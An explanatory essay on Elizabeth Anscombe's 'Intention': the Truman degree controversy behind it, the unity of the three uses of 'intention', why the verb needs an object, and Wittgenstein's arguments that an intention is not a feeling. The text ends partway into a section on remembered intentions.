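# Anscombe on Intention: Why It Is Not a Feeling, and How Intentions Are Attributed

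## Anscombe, Wittgenstein and three ways of speaking of intention

During a birthday party a woman gets up and goes upstairs. A guest asks her husband where she is going, and he says that she intends to fetch her camera. People often say such things about one another, and he is probably right, but it is harder to say what makes him right. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1919–2001) thought that an enquiry into intention should start with what the woman is doing. It seems natural to start instead with her state of mind, and to think of the intention as something that she knows directly, that her husband can only guess at, and that causes her to walk upstairs.

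In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957, §4) argues that what a man physically does is the first thing to consider when asking what he intends. An observer can usually say straight off what a man is doing, such as sitting in a chair writing, and such a description is very often a true description of what he intends. She also explains why his physical actions can seem the last thing worth considering. We suppose that he is the sole authority on his own intentions. He can also form an intention and do nothing about it, because something prevents him or he changes his mind, and the intention may still be complete, though "a purely interior thing".

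In the lecture notes *Anscombe II*, Holton sets Anscombe's concession that an intention can be purely interior beside her demand that we look at actions first. Holton adds that she is surely no behaviourist, meaning someone who takes talk of minds to be only talk of behaviour. Her claim is about the order of the enquiry. She accepts that some intentions are never acted on, and she returns to intentions for the future in the last three sections, after giving her account of intentional action.

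Intention is easy to confuse with intentionality, the philosopher's word for being about or directed at something. Beliefs and fears have intentionality, as intentions do. For example, a man's fear of burglars is about burglars, though he intends nothing by it.

### From the Truman protest to the book

Anscombe took a degree in classics and philosophy at Oxford and moved in 1942 to Cambridge, where she met Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), who in his later work traced many philosophical problems to confusion about how we use words. Teichman (2001), in *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, a memoir for the British Academy, estimates that she was his friend and student for most of seven years. She translated his *Philosophical Investigations*, the first part under his guidance, and his will named her as one of three literary executors. In 1970 she took the Cambridge chair he had once held.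 She was a Catholic convert and held that some kinds of action must never be done, whatever good may come of them.

That conviction brought her into a public quarrel. On 1 May 1956 Oxford's academics met to consider an honorary degree for Harry Truman, who as President had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Anscombe, then at Somerville College, opposed it on the ground that Truman was a murderer. Her pamphlet *Mr. Truman's Degree* (Anscombe, 1956) argues that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder. By "innocent" it means "not harming", which covers everyone who is neither fighting nor supplying the fighters with the means to fight. Someone who attacks munitions factories as carefully as he can is not a murderer merely because he knows for certain that some innocent people will die. The charge against Truman therefore depends on what he intended.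 Anscombe thought his intention was obvious, since the deaths in the two cities were the means by which the Allies sought surrender.

Truman's defenders found this less obvious, and one protested that you cannot hold a man responsible just because his signature is at the foot of the order. Anscombe dismissed this as something to say on the occasion. A large majority approved the degree; Teichman counts four votes against, including the philosopher Philippa Foot's. Truman collected the degree in June and told a reporter that he would do it all over again.

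The following February, the philosopher Nowell-Smith raised the point about the signature again, more sharply. His was one of the furious letters that followed a BBC radio talk in which Anscombe had argued, with heavy sarcasm, that Oxford moral philosophy could not be corrupting the young, because it only taught them what the country already believed. He asked whether Truman's act had been signing an order, killing a number of Japanese, or saving a number of lives. If it was only the signing, there is nothing to condemn. If the killing belongs to the act because Truman foresaw it, then saving the lives he expected to save seems to belong to it too. Anscombe admitted in reply that it is colossally difficult to make out the character of an act, and remarked that she lectured on such problems at Oxford. Those lectures, from January to March 1957, became *Intention*.

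Wiseman, in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, reads the whole book as an answer to the question of how we tell the character of an act. John Haldane, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, says that Truman's defenders led her to write it. The dates fit his account, but not the narrower story that Nowell-Smith's letter prompted the book, since the lectures had begun before the letter appeared. A reader new to *Intention* would not guess this background, because the book hardly discusses ethics, although its central example is a man pumping poisoned water into a house. The connection to ethics is plainer in "Modern Moral Philosophy", published in January 1958. In a passage that Holton quotes at length in *Anscombe I*, Anscombe says that ethics cannot explain why an unjust act is bad until we have an account of what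 a human action is, and of how the intentions in it affect its description.

Most people now read a version of the text that dates from slightly after the quarrel. *Anscombe's Intentions*, a comparison of the versions, lists the changes Anscombe made in a second impression of 1958 and in the second edition of 1963, which Harvard University Press reprinted in 2000. Most of the changes are in her discussion of Aristotle on practical reasoning. Philosophers commonly quote the 1963 wording but date it to 1957.

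### Three uses, one concept

The first section of the book sorts our talk of intention under three heads. The woman at the party can illustrate them all:

- **Expression of intention for the future.** She says "I am going to fetch my camera", and she is saying what she will do, as opposed to estimating what will happen.
- **Intentional action.** She is fetching her camera intentionally, or on purpose.
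- **Intention with which.** She is going upstairs with the intention of fetching her camera, or in order to fetch it.

Anscombe warns against taking any one of these for the whole topic. Someone who thinks only about the first will say that intention always concerns the future. That is false of the second, because a person can do something on purpose with no thought of what comes after. He may then decide that the word "intentional" is misleading because it has little to do with "intention". Or he may refuse to call anything intentional unless the agent had some further aim in doing it, which rules out a great deal that people plainly do on purpose. These difficulties make it tempting to give up and say that the word "intention" has several senses.

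She thinks this implausible. Some words, such as "bank", really are ambiguous, and a person can know all about river banks without ever having heard of the financial kind. It is hard to imagine someone who fully understands "I am going to fetch my camera" but sees no connection between saying it and then going upstairs on purpose to get the camera. Anscombe concludes that when we feel driven to speak of different senses of a word that is clearly not ambiguous, we are "pretty much in the dark" about the concept. This argument is thin, and she offers little more in §1. Melamed (2020), in *Anscombe and the Unity of Intention*, calls the view her conviction, which seems the right word, since she still has to justify it in the remaining 51 sections.

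In §23 Anscombe partly explains how the three divisions of §1 are connected. Suppose someone meets the woman on the stairs and asks why she is going up. It makes no difference whether she says "I am going to fetch my camera", "I am fetching my camera" or "in order to fetch my camera". To that extent, Anscombe says, the three divisions are "simply equivalent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) points out that saying someone is doing a thing does not imply that she will finish it or has got far with it. A man can be crossing the road and be hit by a car as he leaves the kerb. So "I am fetching my camera" is already true on the stairs, even though the woman's hands are empty and the camera is still in a drawer, and it differs very little from "I am going to fetch my camera".

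Anscombe writes "to a certain extent", and there are exceptions. If the woman resolves on Monday to photograph the garden on Saturday and does nothing about it on Monday, she has an intention for the future with no obvious action to go with it. If she doodles on a napkin, she draws intentionally but may have no further aim. Holton reads Anscombe as not much troubled by such cases, because she wants to know why the three uses generally go together, and exceptions are compatible with that. Her most interesting support for the connection is a thought experiment in §20, in which nobody ever expresses an intention for the future or acts with a further aim, so everyone who is asked why he is doing something can only answer "for no particular reason". She argues that neither the question "Why?" nor intentional action would then exist. The doodler counts as acting intentionally because she belongs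 among people who can usually say more than that when asked why. If that is right, the second use depends on the other two, and the hypothesis of three separate senses is hard to maintain.

Melamed also suggests that the three are kinds of statement with different functions, rather than three senses of "intention". In an expression of intention, the speaker voices her own understanding of what she is doing or will do. A remark that somebody is doing something intentionally is a report of the kind an onlooker can make. The third kind combines a question about an action with its answer. One person asks, "Why are you going upstairs?", the other replies with her intention, and together they yield "She is going upstairs to fetch her camera". This account is tidier than anything in Anscombe, but it shows how one concept could appear in all three kinds of statement without changing its meaning.

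### Describing a practice or building a theory

Anscombe learned from Wittgenstein a method he called grammatical investigation. Grammar in his sense covers much more than the form of sentences, and includes what would justify them. "I am going to be sick" and "I am going to take a walk" (§2) have the same form but would be justified differently. Everyone can hear the difference, but Anscombe says it does not help to call the first a prediction and the second an expression of intention, because we still have to say what a prediction and an expression of intention are.

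McGinn, in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, illustrates the method with an example from Wittgenstein. One person writes down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, while another tries to find the rule and suddenly says "Now I can go on". At that moment the formula n² + n − 1 may have occurred to him, or he may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or he may just have felt that it was easy. None of these is the understanding itself, since the formula might occur to someone who had no idea what to do with it. Wittgenstein asks in what circumstances a person is entitled to say the words, rather than looking for a further, more elusive inner event. Those circumstances include things well outside the moment, such as having learned algebra and having used formulas before. Anscombe treats "intend" in much the same way. Teichman notes two more habits that she took from Wittgenstein: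 asking how we learn a concept, and asking what concepts we would have if the world were very different, as in the thought experiment of §20.

Readers disagree about how to interpret *Intention*. On the usual reading, it contains a theory of action, or the beginnings of one. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the founding document of contemporary philosophy of action, and the Stanford entry on intention holds that the main task of the subject is to uncover the unity of the three forms. The obvious way to do that is to explain two of them in terms of the third. In 1963 Donald Davidson tried to do without a separate state of intending. He argued that an action is intentional because of its relation to something the agent wants and a belief that the action fits that want. By 1978 he had decided that this account left out a person who intends to write a review but has not yet opened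 the book. Most philosophers have since taken the state of intending as basic and explained intentional action in terms of it. Judged as a contribution to this project, Anscombe's book has large gaps. Reviewing it in 1960, P. L. Heath thought it had hardly got beyond a first draft.

Wiseman thinks this judges the book by an aim Anscombe never had. On Wiseman's reading, Anscombe describes how we use certain kinds of statement and offers no hypothesis about the states and movements behind them. McGinn largely agrees, and takes the aim to be to bring out an order in a practice that even children have mastered, not to explain it. There is decent evidence for this reading in the text. In §42 Anscombe says that Aristotle's account of practical reasoning would in general be absurd as a description of actual mental processes, and that its interest lies in an order "which is there whenever actions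 are done with intentions". She says she had found the same order herself. *Anscombe’s Intentions* records a smaller sign. In 1957 Anscombe began §6 by promising to "justify" her account of intentional action, but the 1963 edition has "clarify" instead. This change does not prove much, especially as she still called what followed a "proposed account".

The descriptive reading has a difficulty of its own, which the reviewer Illtyd Trethowan raised as early as January 1958. If the book only describes what every competent speaker can already do, and leaves out ethics as well, it is unclear why anyone should care about the result. Wiseman's answer goes back to Nowell-Smith, who had assumed that an act is either what the agent does at the moment or that plus everything the agent foresees. A careful description of how we say what people are doing shows that we use neither rule. That seems a fair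 answer to the charge of triviality, but it does not quite settle what sort of book this is, and McGinn herself sees the problem. Whether "intention" is a single concept across its three uses is an untypical question for Wittgenstein, and it leads Anscombe to conclusions about the essential nature of the concept that have no parallel in his work. Someone could understand English and still deny these conclusions, so in that respect they look like philosophical theses, even if the evidence for them consists entirely of reminders about how we talk.

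## The verb "intend" and why it needs an object

If the husband at the party had said only "She intends", the guest would have asked, "Intends to do what?" "She is in pain" or "She feels uneasy" might also lead to questions, but each tells the guest something on its own. In that sense intention is an incomplete notion. The phrase "incomplete notion" describes Anscombe's view but does not come from *Intention*. If she ever used it, it may have been in conversation. The American philosopher O. K. Bouwsma talked philosophy with her and with Wittgenstein between 1949 and 1951, and *Bouwsma's 1949-1951 Commonplace Book (selections)* (Hustwit and Bouwsma, 2023) includes some of his discussions with her.

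Anscombe uses the formula "A intends X" in §4, and a description of what A is doing will often supply the X. Some remarks about intention leave the X implicit. If a husband asks his wife, "Do you intend to stay for the cake?", she can answer "I do", because his question supplies the rest. If she breaks a plate intentionally, the words "breaks a plate" already describe what she intended.

The object matters so much because we have almost nothing else to tell one intention from another. A pain has a place and a quality, so a doctor can distinguish a dull ache in the knee from a stabbing pain in the chest without asking what either is about. Suppose the woman at the party has two intentions at four o'clock, to fetch her camera and to telephone her sister. They belong to the same person at the same time, but they are distinct because she would carry out one by fetching the camera and the other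 by making a call.

Wittgenstein made this point about wishes. In a passage that Crane discusses in *Wittgenstein on intentionality and mental representation*, Wittgenstein equates the wish for something to happen with the wish that its happening would satisfy. He calls this a rule for signs, meaning that it is part of how we identify wishes and not a discovery about them. We do not have to grant a wish to learn which wish it was. Crane objects that such remarks do nothing to solve the problem of intentionality, which is how a state of mind can be about something at all. That seems right, because a rule for identifying the woman's intention by her camera does not explain how she comes to have the camera in mind. But the incompleteness claim needs only the rule, so Crane's objection need not undermine it.

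### Feelings with and without an object

Fear and longing, unlike pain, usually have an object. In the *Blue Book*, dictated to students at Cambridge in 1933–34, Wittgenstein considers people who say that they feel a longing but do not know what they are longing for, or that they feel fear but are not afraid of anything in particular. One way to describe them is to use the verbs intransitively, so that "I fear" works like "I cry". People usually cry about something, but we could describe the tears and sobbing without mentioning it. Another way is to insist that fear always has an object and to say, "I am afraid of something, but I don't know of what." Wittgenstein then imagines someone whose vague fear is followed by an experience that makes him say, "Now I know what I was afraid of." Wittgenstein thinks we can describe the earlier fear either as having had an object all along or as having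 had none.

An intention must be an intention to do something, even if the person can describe it only vaguely. A man who says "I intend to do something about that noise, but I don't know what" has still told us what he intends. A woman who reaches the landing and forgets why she came up can say "I was going to get something", and a moment later she may remember the camera. But if there was nothing she had been going to get or do, she had no intention that she could have forgotten. Anxiety is different, because an anxious person who finds out that there was nothing he was anxious about was still anxious.

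Wittgenstein later planned a classification of psychological concepts that separated directed emotions, such as fear of something, from undirected ones. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’* finds a close parallel between that plan and roughly the first twenty sections of *Intention*. Both include a warning against confusing the object of an emotion with its cause. In Anscombe's example in §10, a child sees a bit of red material on the stairs and thinks his nurse has told him it is a bit of Satan (presumably she said "satin"). He is frightened of the material, but the nurse's remark caused his fright. The same distinction applies to the woman at the party. If her daughter's shout that the candles were lit sent her upstairs, the shout is part of the cause, but what she intends is still to fetch the camera.

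Other states of mind need an object too. "She believes" and "she hopes" are incomplete until we say what she believes or hopes, and so is "she is afraid" when the fear is directed at something. The need for an object therefore distinguishes intending from being in pain and from undirected moods, but it doesn't rule out that an intention is a directed feeling. Anscombe has other arguments against that view.

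### What sort of thing an object is

Anscombe's fullest account of objects in this sense is in her 1965 essay "The Intentionality of Sensation", reprinted in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (Anscombe 1981). The essay is mainly about seeing and hearing, but it starts with the word "object". Nowadays an object is usually a thing, such as the objects the police find in a man's pockets. In older usage an object was always the object *of* something, as it still is in "object of desire", and "subject" meant the thing as it is in reality. Anscombe illustrates this reversal of meaning with someone looking at a spray of leaves. In the old sense of the words, there must "subjectively" be a definite number of leaves that he sees, but "objectively" there need not be, because he may see leaves without seeing any particular number of them.

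She explains the older sense with an example from school grammar. A teacher takes the sentence "John sent Mary a book" and asks what John sent Mary. The pupil answers "A book", which the teacher says is the direct object. Anscombe concludes that the direct object is not a particular book that the words stand for, since the teacher made the sentence up and it would be silly to ask which book. It is not the words either, because the sentence is not about John sending Mary some words. She thinks it is wrong to expect a definition of the form "an object is such-and-such". We understand the term when we can answer the teacher's question, which we do by repeating the phrase.

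Anscombe goes through this grammar exercise because nobody is tempted to think that John really sent Mary a direct object, and through it a book, but philosophers have been tempted to make the parallel mistake about the mind. The Greeks worshipped Zeus, not their idea of Zeus, though it can seem that they must have worshipped the idea because Zeus does not exist. Similarly, when the woman on the stairs intends to fetch her camera but has not yet done so, it can seem that what she intends must be something already present, perhaps a plan or a picture in her mind. But she intends to fetch the camera, as she would say if asked, and on Anscombe's account it makes no sense to ask what kind of existence the fetching has before she does it.

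Anscombe says in the essay that she is using "grammatical" in its ordinary sense, as her example of the direct object shows. This sense is narrower than the sense of "grammar" that matters in *Intention*. Crane reports that she later took Wittgenstein to have meant syntax and the forms of words, and objects that Wittgenstein's examples do not fit this reading. For example, someone who denies that one plays patience by oneself has made no syntactic mistake, but does not understand what patience is. The need for an object seems to be grammatical in both senses. "She intends" is an unfinished English sentence, and someone who thought one could intend without intending anything would not understand what intending is.

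Readers sometimes put the view more simply than Anscombe did. The abstract of *Sensation and the Grammar of Life* (2021) calls an intentional object a description that has the characteristics of the concept of intention. Anscombe wrote that a word or phrase *gives* the object by giving a description under which the person worships, aims or thinks. The difference is small, but if the object were itself a description, the Greeks would have worshipped a description, a conclusion she wanted to avoid.

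### Three marks taken from intention

Anscombe derives the characteristics of intentional objects from three facts about intended action. A man may mean to use a pen without meaning to use Smith's pen, although the pen is Smith's. He may mean to put a book down on the table without meaning to put it in any particular spot, although he has to put it in one. And he may make a slip of the pen, so that the act he intended does not happen. She finds the same three features in the objects of verbs such as "worship" and "think of".

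The legend of Oedipus shows how they apply to "intend". Oedipus married Jocasta, the widowed queen of Thebes, without knowing that she was his mother.

- **Not every true description will do.** Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta. Jocasta was his mother, but we cannot conclude that he intended to marry his mother.
- **The object may be indeterminate.** He could intend to marry her without intending to have any particular number of guests. No actual wedding has an indefinite number of guests.
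- **The object need not exist.** If Jocasta had died the night before, there would have been no wedding, but "to marry Jocasta" would still have been the right answer to the question what he had intended.

Anscombe says that the features are connected. Someone can think of a man without thinking of a man of any particular height, but he cannot hit a man who has no particular height. Because he can think of the man without thinking of his height, a true description that mentions the height may not be one under which he is thinking of him. Similarly, Oedipus's intention does not include Jocasta's relation to him, so he does not intend to marry her under the description that mentions it.

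In the essay, Anscombe defines an intentional verb as one that takes an intentional object, and intentional objects as a kind of direct object. "To intend" is normally followed by an infinitive, so by her definition it is not an intentional verb, even though intentional verbs are named after intention. She admits that this may seem paradoxical, and softens it with a construction that does fit the definition, "to believe ___ to be a scoundrel". One could do the same for intention, as in "She intends the photograph to be a surprise". The problem is mostly one of terminology, but it means that the three marks apply to the object of an intention by analogy. Here the object that may not exist is primarily an action, which fails to exist by not happening.

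Anscombe traces the verb to a Latin phrase for aiming a bow, and her most useful example is about aiming. A man aims at what he takes for a stag, but it is his father. A witness reports, "He aimed at his father." Anscombe says this is true in the sense that "his father" gives the *material* object of the aiming, while the intentional object is a stag. We find the material object by looking for another description under which the man was aiming, one that fits something really there. He was aiming at a dark patch against the foliage, and the patch was his father's hat, with his father's head in it. If he had hallucinated the whole scene and happened to hit his father, no such description would be available, and his father would not be even the material object of his aim.

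A messenger who announced that Oedipus had intended to marry his mother could defend himself in the same way. He would be telling the truth if he meant only that the woman Oedipus intended to marry was his mother. We would have to ask him whether that was all he meant, as Anscombe would have us question the witness. People who report an intention often choose words that interest their audience, and the agent may not accept those words.

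It is doubtful that the three marks single out minds. Place, in *Vagueness as a mark of dispositional intentionality*, argues that purely physical dispositions have all of them. A fragile glass, for instance, is liable to break but may never do so, and its fragility does not determine how many pieces it would break into. In an earlier paper, Place had concluded that intentionality is the mark of the dispositional, not the mental. Anscombe's essay only requires the marks to show what certain verbs have in common. But the objection means that we cannot establish that a thing has intentions just by showing that it is directed at an indeterminate result that may never come about, because the same is true of a fragile glass.

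### What can complete the verb

Only some things can complete "she intends". She can believe that she left the camera at the beach yesterday, regret it and wish that she had not, but she cannot now intend not to have left it there. "I intend to have found it by six o'clock" makes sense because six o'clock has not come yet. The object must normally also be something she can do. She can hope to win a lottery she has a ticket for, but it is odd for her to say that she intends to win it unless she can rig the draw.

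"Normally" is needed because people can intend to do things they are not sure they can do. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) gives the example of someone who tries hard to make ten carbon copies at once and cannot tell whether he has succeeded until he checks. People can even intend to do something that has become impossible, as long as they do not know it. The Stanford entry on intention describes a man who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has already taken a wrong turn.

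The limit therefore depends more on what the agent thinks than on what is possible. In §22 Anscombe considers a man who says he is going upstairs to get his camera and agrees, when told, that the camera is in the cellar. If he cannot explain how going up will help, we cannot make sense of his answer or accept it as stating the intention with which he is going up. An absurd belief would be enough to make his answer intelligible. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, reads her as allowing that a sufficiently ignorant person could believe that a dignified official could call off an eclipse. Presumably such a person could also petition the official with the intention of getting the eclipse called off.

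Millgram also finds in the early sections of the book an argument from these limits to the conclusion that intentions are not mental states at all. Roughly, if intentions are mental states, some present feature must make them intentions, such as the way they interact with other states and with behaviour. But features of that sort don't seem to limit what a state can be about. A belief can be about the past, the present or the future, and many philosophers would say the same of a desire. So if intentions were mental states, it should be possible to intend the past. Since it is not possible, intentions are not mental states.

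Millgram does not find this argument persuasive as it stands. If the role of an intention is to direct what a person does, it must be about what the person is doing or has still to do, because nobody can direct what is already over. This is the restriction that the argument said a mental state could not have. The Stanford entry makes a similar reply on behalf of those who think that intentions are mental states: if an intention is a representation that guides what it represents, its object must be something that can be guided. Anscombe herself would not have accepted the step about desire, since in §36 she denies that the X in "A wants X" can be just anything we can describe.

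Millgram then suggests that Anscombe was not relying on the argument he has criticised. On his reading, the intention is the form of the action, as a statue's shape is the form of the bronze, and a form cannot exist apart from its matter. The control of an action under way is always directed at the part that remains to be done, which explains why intention concerns the future. Mental states may turn out to produce this order, but he thinks Anscombe would leave the question of how it is produced to cognitive scientists. This account is attractive for the woman on the stairs, but it is harder to apply to her Monday resolution to photograph the garden on Saturday, since on Tuesday there seems to be no action for the intention to be the form of. Both sides can explain why nobody intends the past, so that fact does not help us choose between them.

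### "Intend to" and "intend that"

English allows both "She intends to photograph the cake" and "She intends that the children should have a photograph". Philosophers disagree about which form is basic. Beliefs are usually beliefs *that* something is so. If every intention were an intention *that* something be so, intending would look much more like believing, a state of mind directed at a possible state of affairs. If the basic form is "intend to", the object of an intention is something to do.

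The Stanford entry sets out the case for "intend to", which it credits mainly to Michael Thompson, a philosopher who has developed Anscombe's ideas. We can easily turn "I intend that p" into "I intend to bring it about that p". The reverse is difficult, even for a sentence as ordinary as "I intend to go home". "I intend that I will be going home" suggests that I do not care whether I get there. "I intend that I will have got home" suggests that I do not mind being carried. "I intend that I go home" sounds like a resolution to go home regularly. Thompson explains this by saying that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, and one can be on the way to doing an action but not a proposition.

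Other philosophers deny that the translation fails, and offer "I intend that I will get home by going home". The sentence is ugly, but it seems to cover both the arrival and the speaker's own part in it. They can also point to intentions that are awkward for Thompson because it is hard to say what action the person is on the way to performing. A man may intend not to be hit by a car as he walks home, to have either a drink with dinner or a dessert but not both, or to read a book tonight if there is nothing on the radio. These cases count against Thompson's explanation more than against the grammatical observation, because each still goes naturally with "intend to".

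Some philosophers think the words after "intend to" leave something out, because a person who intends to do a thing always intends to do it *intentionally*. The Stanford entry responds with the example of a man who intends to skip breakfast and then skips it because he has forgotten about it. It counts his intention as fulfilled, although he did not skip breakfast intentionally. If that is correct, the object of his intention was simply to skip breakfast. Some people will feel that he was only lucky, and may want to distinguish an intention's coming true from the person's carrying it out. Either way, the man has told us what he intends when he says "to skip breakfast".

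"Intend that" is most natural when someone else is to act, as when a mother intends that her son shall go to university. Even then we expect her to do something about it, if only by nagging him. If she means to leave everything to him and to chance, "hopes" is the better word. So "intend that" may be closer to "intend to" than the debate suggests, since with both the speaker must say what is to come about and the agent must play some part in bringing it about.

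### Incomplete notions and complete intentions

An intention can depend on something outside it even when the sentence reporting it is complete. In §337 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that an intention is embedded in "human customs and institutions", and that he could not intend to play chess if there were no such game. Likewise, Oedipus could not have intended to marry Jocasta in a society without marriage, and no ancient Roman ever intended to fetch her camera. Yet "Oedipus intends to marry Jocasta" is a complete sentence, and a speaker does not have to add that there is such a thing as marriage.

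An action in progress is unfinished in another way. While the woman is still on the stairs, she has not yet fetched the camera, but her intention to fetch it is already complete, and we can state it in full.

Intention is an incomplete notion in the sense that the verb "intend" needs an object. This is consistent with Anscombe's remark in §4 that an intention never acted on may still be "complete". Suppose a man decides to paint the fence and then changes his mind before he has bought any paint. His intention had an object, and fences and paint exist. The intention was fully formed when he made the decision, and only the painting is missing.

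Speaks thinks the end of §4 is disappointing if Anscombe means it as an argument that intentions depend on actions. We learn about electrons from the blips they cause on a measuring device, but electrons do not depend on blips. Similarly, we may learn about people's intentions from their actions even though the intentions do not depend on those actions. Speaks suggests a better reading, in which Anscombe claims that we cannot understand intentions for the future without first understanding intentional action.

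The verb's need for an object gives that reading some support. A physicist can say what an electron is, by its mass and charge, without mentioning blips, but nobody can say what the man's intention was without mentioning painting a fence, and "painting a fence" is a description of something people do. This links intention to action in a way that does not depend on how we find out about other people's intentions, but the link is weaker than Anscombe wants. We also cannot specify someone's belief that it is raining without mentioning rain, and few people would conclude that her belief is anything other than a state of her mind.

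## Why an intention is not a feeling

If the woman's intention is a state of her mind, it can easily be mistaken for a feeling, an episode in consciousness that she notices and everyone else has to infer. When someone on the stairs asks what she is up to, she answers at once, without watching her feet or working anything out. Her husband can easily be wrong about her intention, and she apparently cannot. Anscombe also conceded that an intention can be complete even if the agent never acts on it. Similarly, someone with a toothache knows about it immediately, while other people depend on what she says and does, and she may say and do nothing.

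The view would also explain what makes an action voluntary. A man who jumps off a wall might move in exactly the same way as a man who is pushed, so the jump seems to need an extra ingredient, which an inner event of willing would supply. Schroeder (2018), in *Wittgenstein and His Legacy*, calls the general picture the inner-object model, in which the mind is a private container and psychological words name the things in it, which only the owner can perceive. People also do sometimes feel something when they make up their minds, such as when they force themselves out of a warm bed in a cold room.

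### The urge to interrupt

In §591 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) asks whether everyone who has an intention has an experience of "tending" towards something. His example favors the view that they do. Someone in a discussion badly wants to object, so he opens his mouth, draws a breath and holds it, then decides not to object and breathes out. Wittgenstein grants that this is an experience of being about to speak, and that anyone watching would know the man had wanted to say something. But the onlooker would know this partly because a discussion is going on. A patient may open her mouth and hold her breath in the same way while a doctor listens to her chest, and she may feel just what the man felt, with no objection in mind.

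The intention can also occur without the feeling. Schroeder points out that ordinary talk is mostly effortless and unpremeditated, yet nobody would call it involuntary. Philosophers overlook this when they take their examples from people who deliberate about lifting a heavy weight, resolve to do it and then strain. Wittgenstein rarely states a premise or draws a conclusion, so any reconstruction is tidier than his text, but the argument seems to be this:

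1. If intending to speak were having a certain feeling, nobody could have the feeling without the intention, or the intention without the feeling.
2. Someone who has no intention of speaking can have the feeling of being about to speak.
3. People often intend to say things, and say them, without any such feeling.
4. So intending to speak is not having that feeling.

An opponent will probably resist the third premise and say that the feeling was there but too faint to notice. In §592 an imagined speaker says he always finds a "mental undertone" when he says "I intend to go away" and means it, though perhaps not always the same one. Wittgenstein asks whether there was no undertone when the speaker repeated someone else's sentence to mock him, and how the speaker separates the undertone from the rest of the experience of speaking. The speaker's concession also weakens his case, because if the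 undertone varies, there is no single feeling to identify with the intention.

The opponent could instead say that an intention is any one of a family of feelings. In *Zettel*, a posthumous collection of remarks, Wittgenstein (1967) considers this move for the verb "allude" (§26). A speaker who alludes to someone may give him a sidelong glance, picture his face or feel a little malicious. Wittgenstein denies that all such cases share a single feature, or that "allude" stands for a family of mental and other processes. On his account, "I alluded to him" means roughly that I wanted my hearers to think of him, and "I wanted" does not describe a state of mind either. He asserts this more than he argues for it, and a defender of the family view could reasonably ask for a fuller argument.

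Wittgenstein gives a better reply in §646 of the *Investigations*. He supposes that a particular tickle accompanies every one of my intentions, and asks what would give me the right to call the tickle the intention. If the answer is "nothing", the third premise matters less than it seemed to, because even a perfect correlation would not make the feeling an intention. An opponent may object that perfect correlations sometimes lead us to conclude that two things are the same, as when people learned that lightning is an electrical discharge. But the discharge explains the flash and the thunder, and it is hard to see what a tickle could explain about an intention. It could not explain why the woman intends to fetch her camera and not to telephone her sister.

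Having a mental image does not settle what someone intends, even though an image, unlike a tickle, can be *of* a camera. Schroeder has an example about thinking that works equally well for intending. A man has to thank his aunt for a present he disliked, and he pictures the parcel and faintly remembers her voice on the telephone. The same images could go through the mind of someone who had resolved not to write to her, or who expected another parcel. *Zettel* §7 has a simpler case. I am writing to one of two friends who have the same name, and everything in the letter so far would suit either, so its contents don't make it a letter to one rather than the other. Wittgenstein looks for the connection between the letter and the friend in what led up to the letter and what follows it.

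Some feelings, such as longing and dread, already have an object, so the objection about the tickle does not apply to them. A longing to fetch the camera is directed at the same thing as an intention to fetch it. But these feelings are still easy to distinguish from intentions. The man in the discussion may long to interrupt but have firmly decided not to, and someone else may intend to go to the dentist, and go, without any longing to be there.

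### Genuine duration

In *Zettel* §45 Wittgenstein says that an intention is not an emotion, a mood, a sensation, an image or a state of consciousness, and that it does not have "genuine duration". In the next remark a man says that he intends to go away tomorrow, and someone asks him when he has this intention, the whole time or on and off. To have an intention on and off, Wittgenstein suggests, would be to form it, drop it and take it up again. A man who thinks about his journey at breakfast, forgets about it during a meeting and remembers it at lunch has not done that. But if his tooth hurt at breakfast and lunch and not during the meeting, we would say that he had toothache on and off. *Zettel* §50 adds that we can interrupt someone's thinking, and perhaps his planning, but that it is not clear what it would be to interrupt his intending.

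Mole (2018), in *Wittgenstein on the duration and timing of mental phenomena*, collects the remarks that explain the phrase. Sensations have genuine duration, so we can say when one begins and ends and whether two occur together. Emotions have genuine duration too, but they also have a course, as when rage flares up and dies down. One test for a state of consciousness is whether a spot check could show that it is still going on. In another remark, Wittgenstein describes a game in which people time an impression with a stopwatch, and says that one could not time knowledge, an ability or understanding in this way. The argument is that sensations, moods and other conscious states go on in a way that one can check from moment to moment, and intentions do not, so intentions are not conscious states.

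Mole doubts that awkward questions about timing prove much by themselves. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle ridiculed the idea of acts of will by asking at which moment a boy on a diving board goes through one. But it is also awkward to say whether the chicken or the egg came first, and that doesn't show that chickens don't exist. States that can't be timed with a stopwatch may still begin and end at definite times. Mole's example is a woman who knows a telephone number from the moment she looks it up until an announcement of the lottery numbers makes her forget it. Similarly, someone might intend to photograph the garden from Monday until it rains on Saturday. So "no genuine duration" has to mean that an intention does not fill the time as a pain does, not that it lasts for no time. An intention can last through a night's sleep, and nobody has to keep checking whether it is still there.

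Mole distinguishes several reasons why a stopwatch may fail to time something. The thing's beginning may be vague, or it may depend on later events, as when nobody can start a watch at the winning goal because nobody yet knows that it will win the match. Or the thing may be a disposition, which would explain why spot checks miss it. Wittgenstein does not say in §45 which reason applies to intention, and he doesn't need to for the argument that intention is not a feeling, because a toothache has none of these peculiarities.

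Mole also quotes a remark about love that seems to fit intention rather well. The remark is that love is not a feeling, because we put love to the test but not pain. Nobody says that a pain can't have been real because it went away so quickly, but people do say things like "You can't really have intended to come, you never even looked up the trains."

### "I was going to say..."

Memory seems to offer better support for the view that an intention is a feeling. Someone interrupted mid-sentence by a telephone call knows ten minutes later exactly how the sentence was going to end. A man feels ashamed because for a moment he was going to deceive a friend, although he did nothing about it. Since the action was either unfinished or never begun, it seems that what they remember must be something inner.

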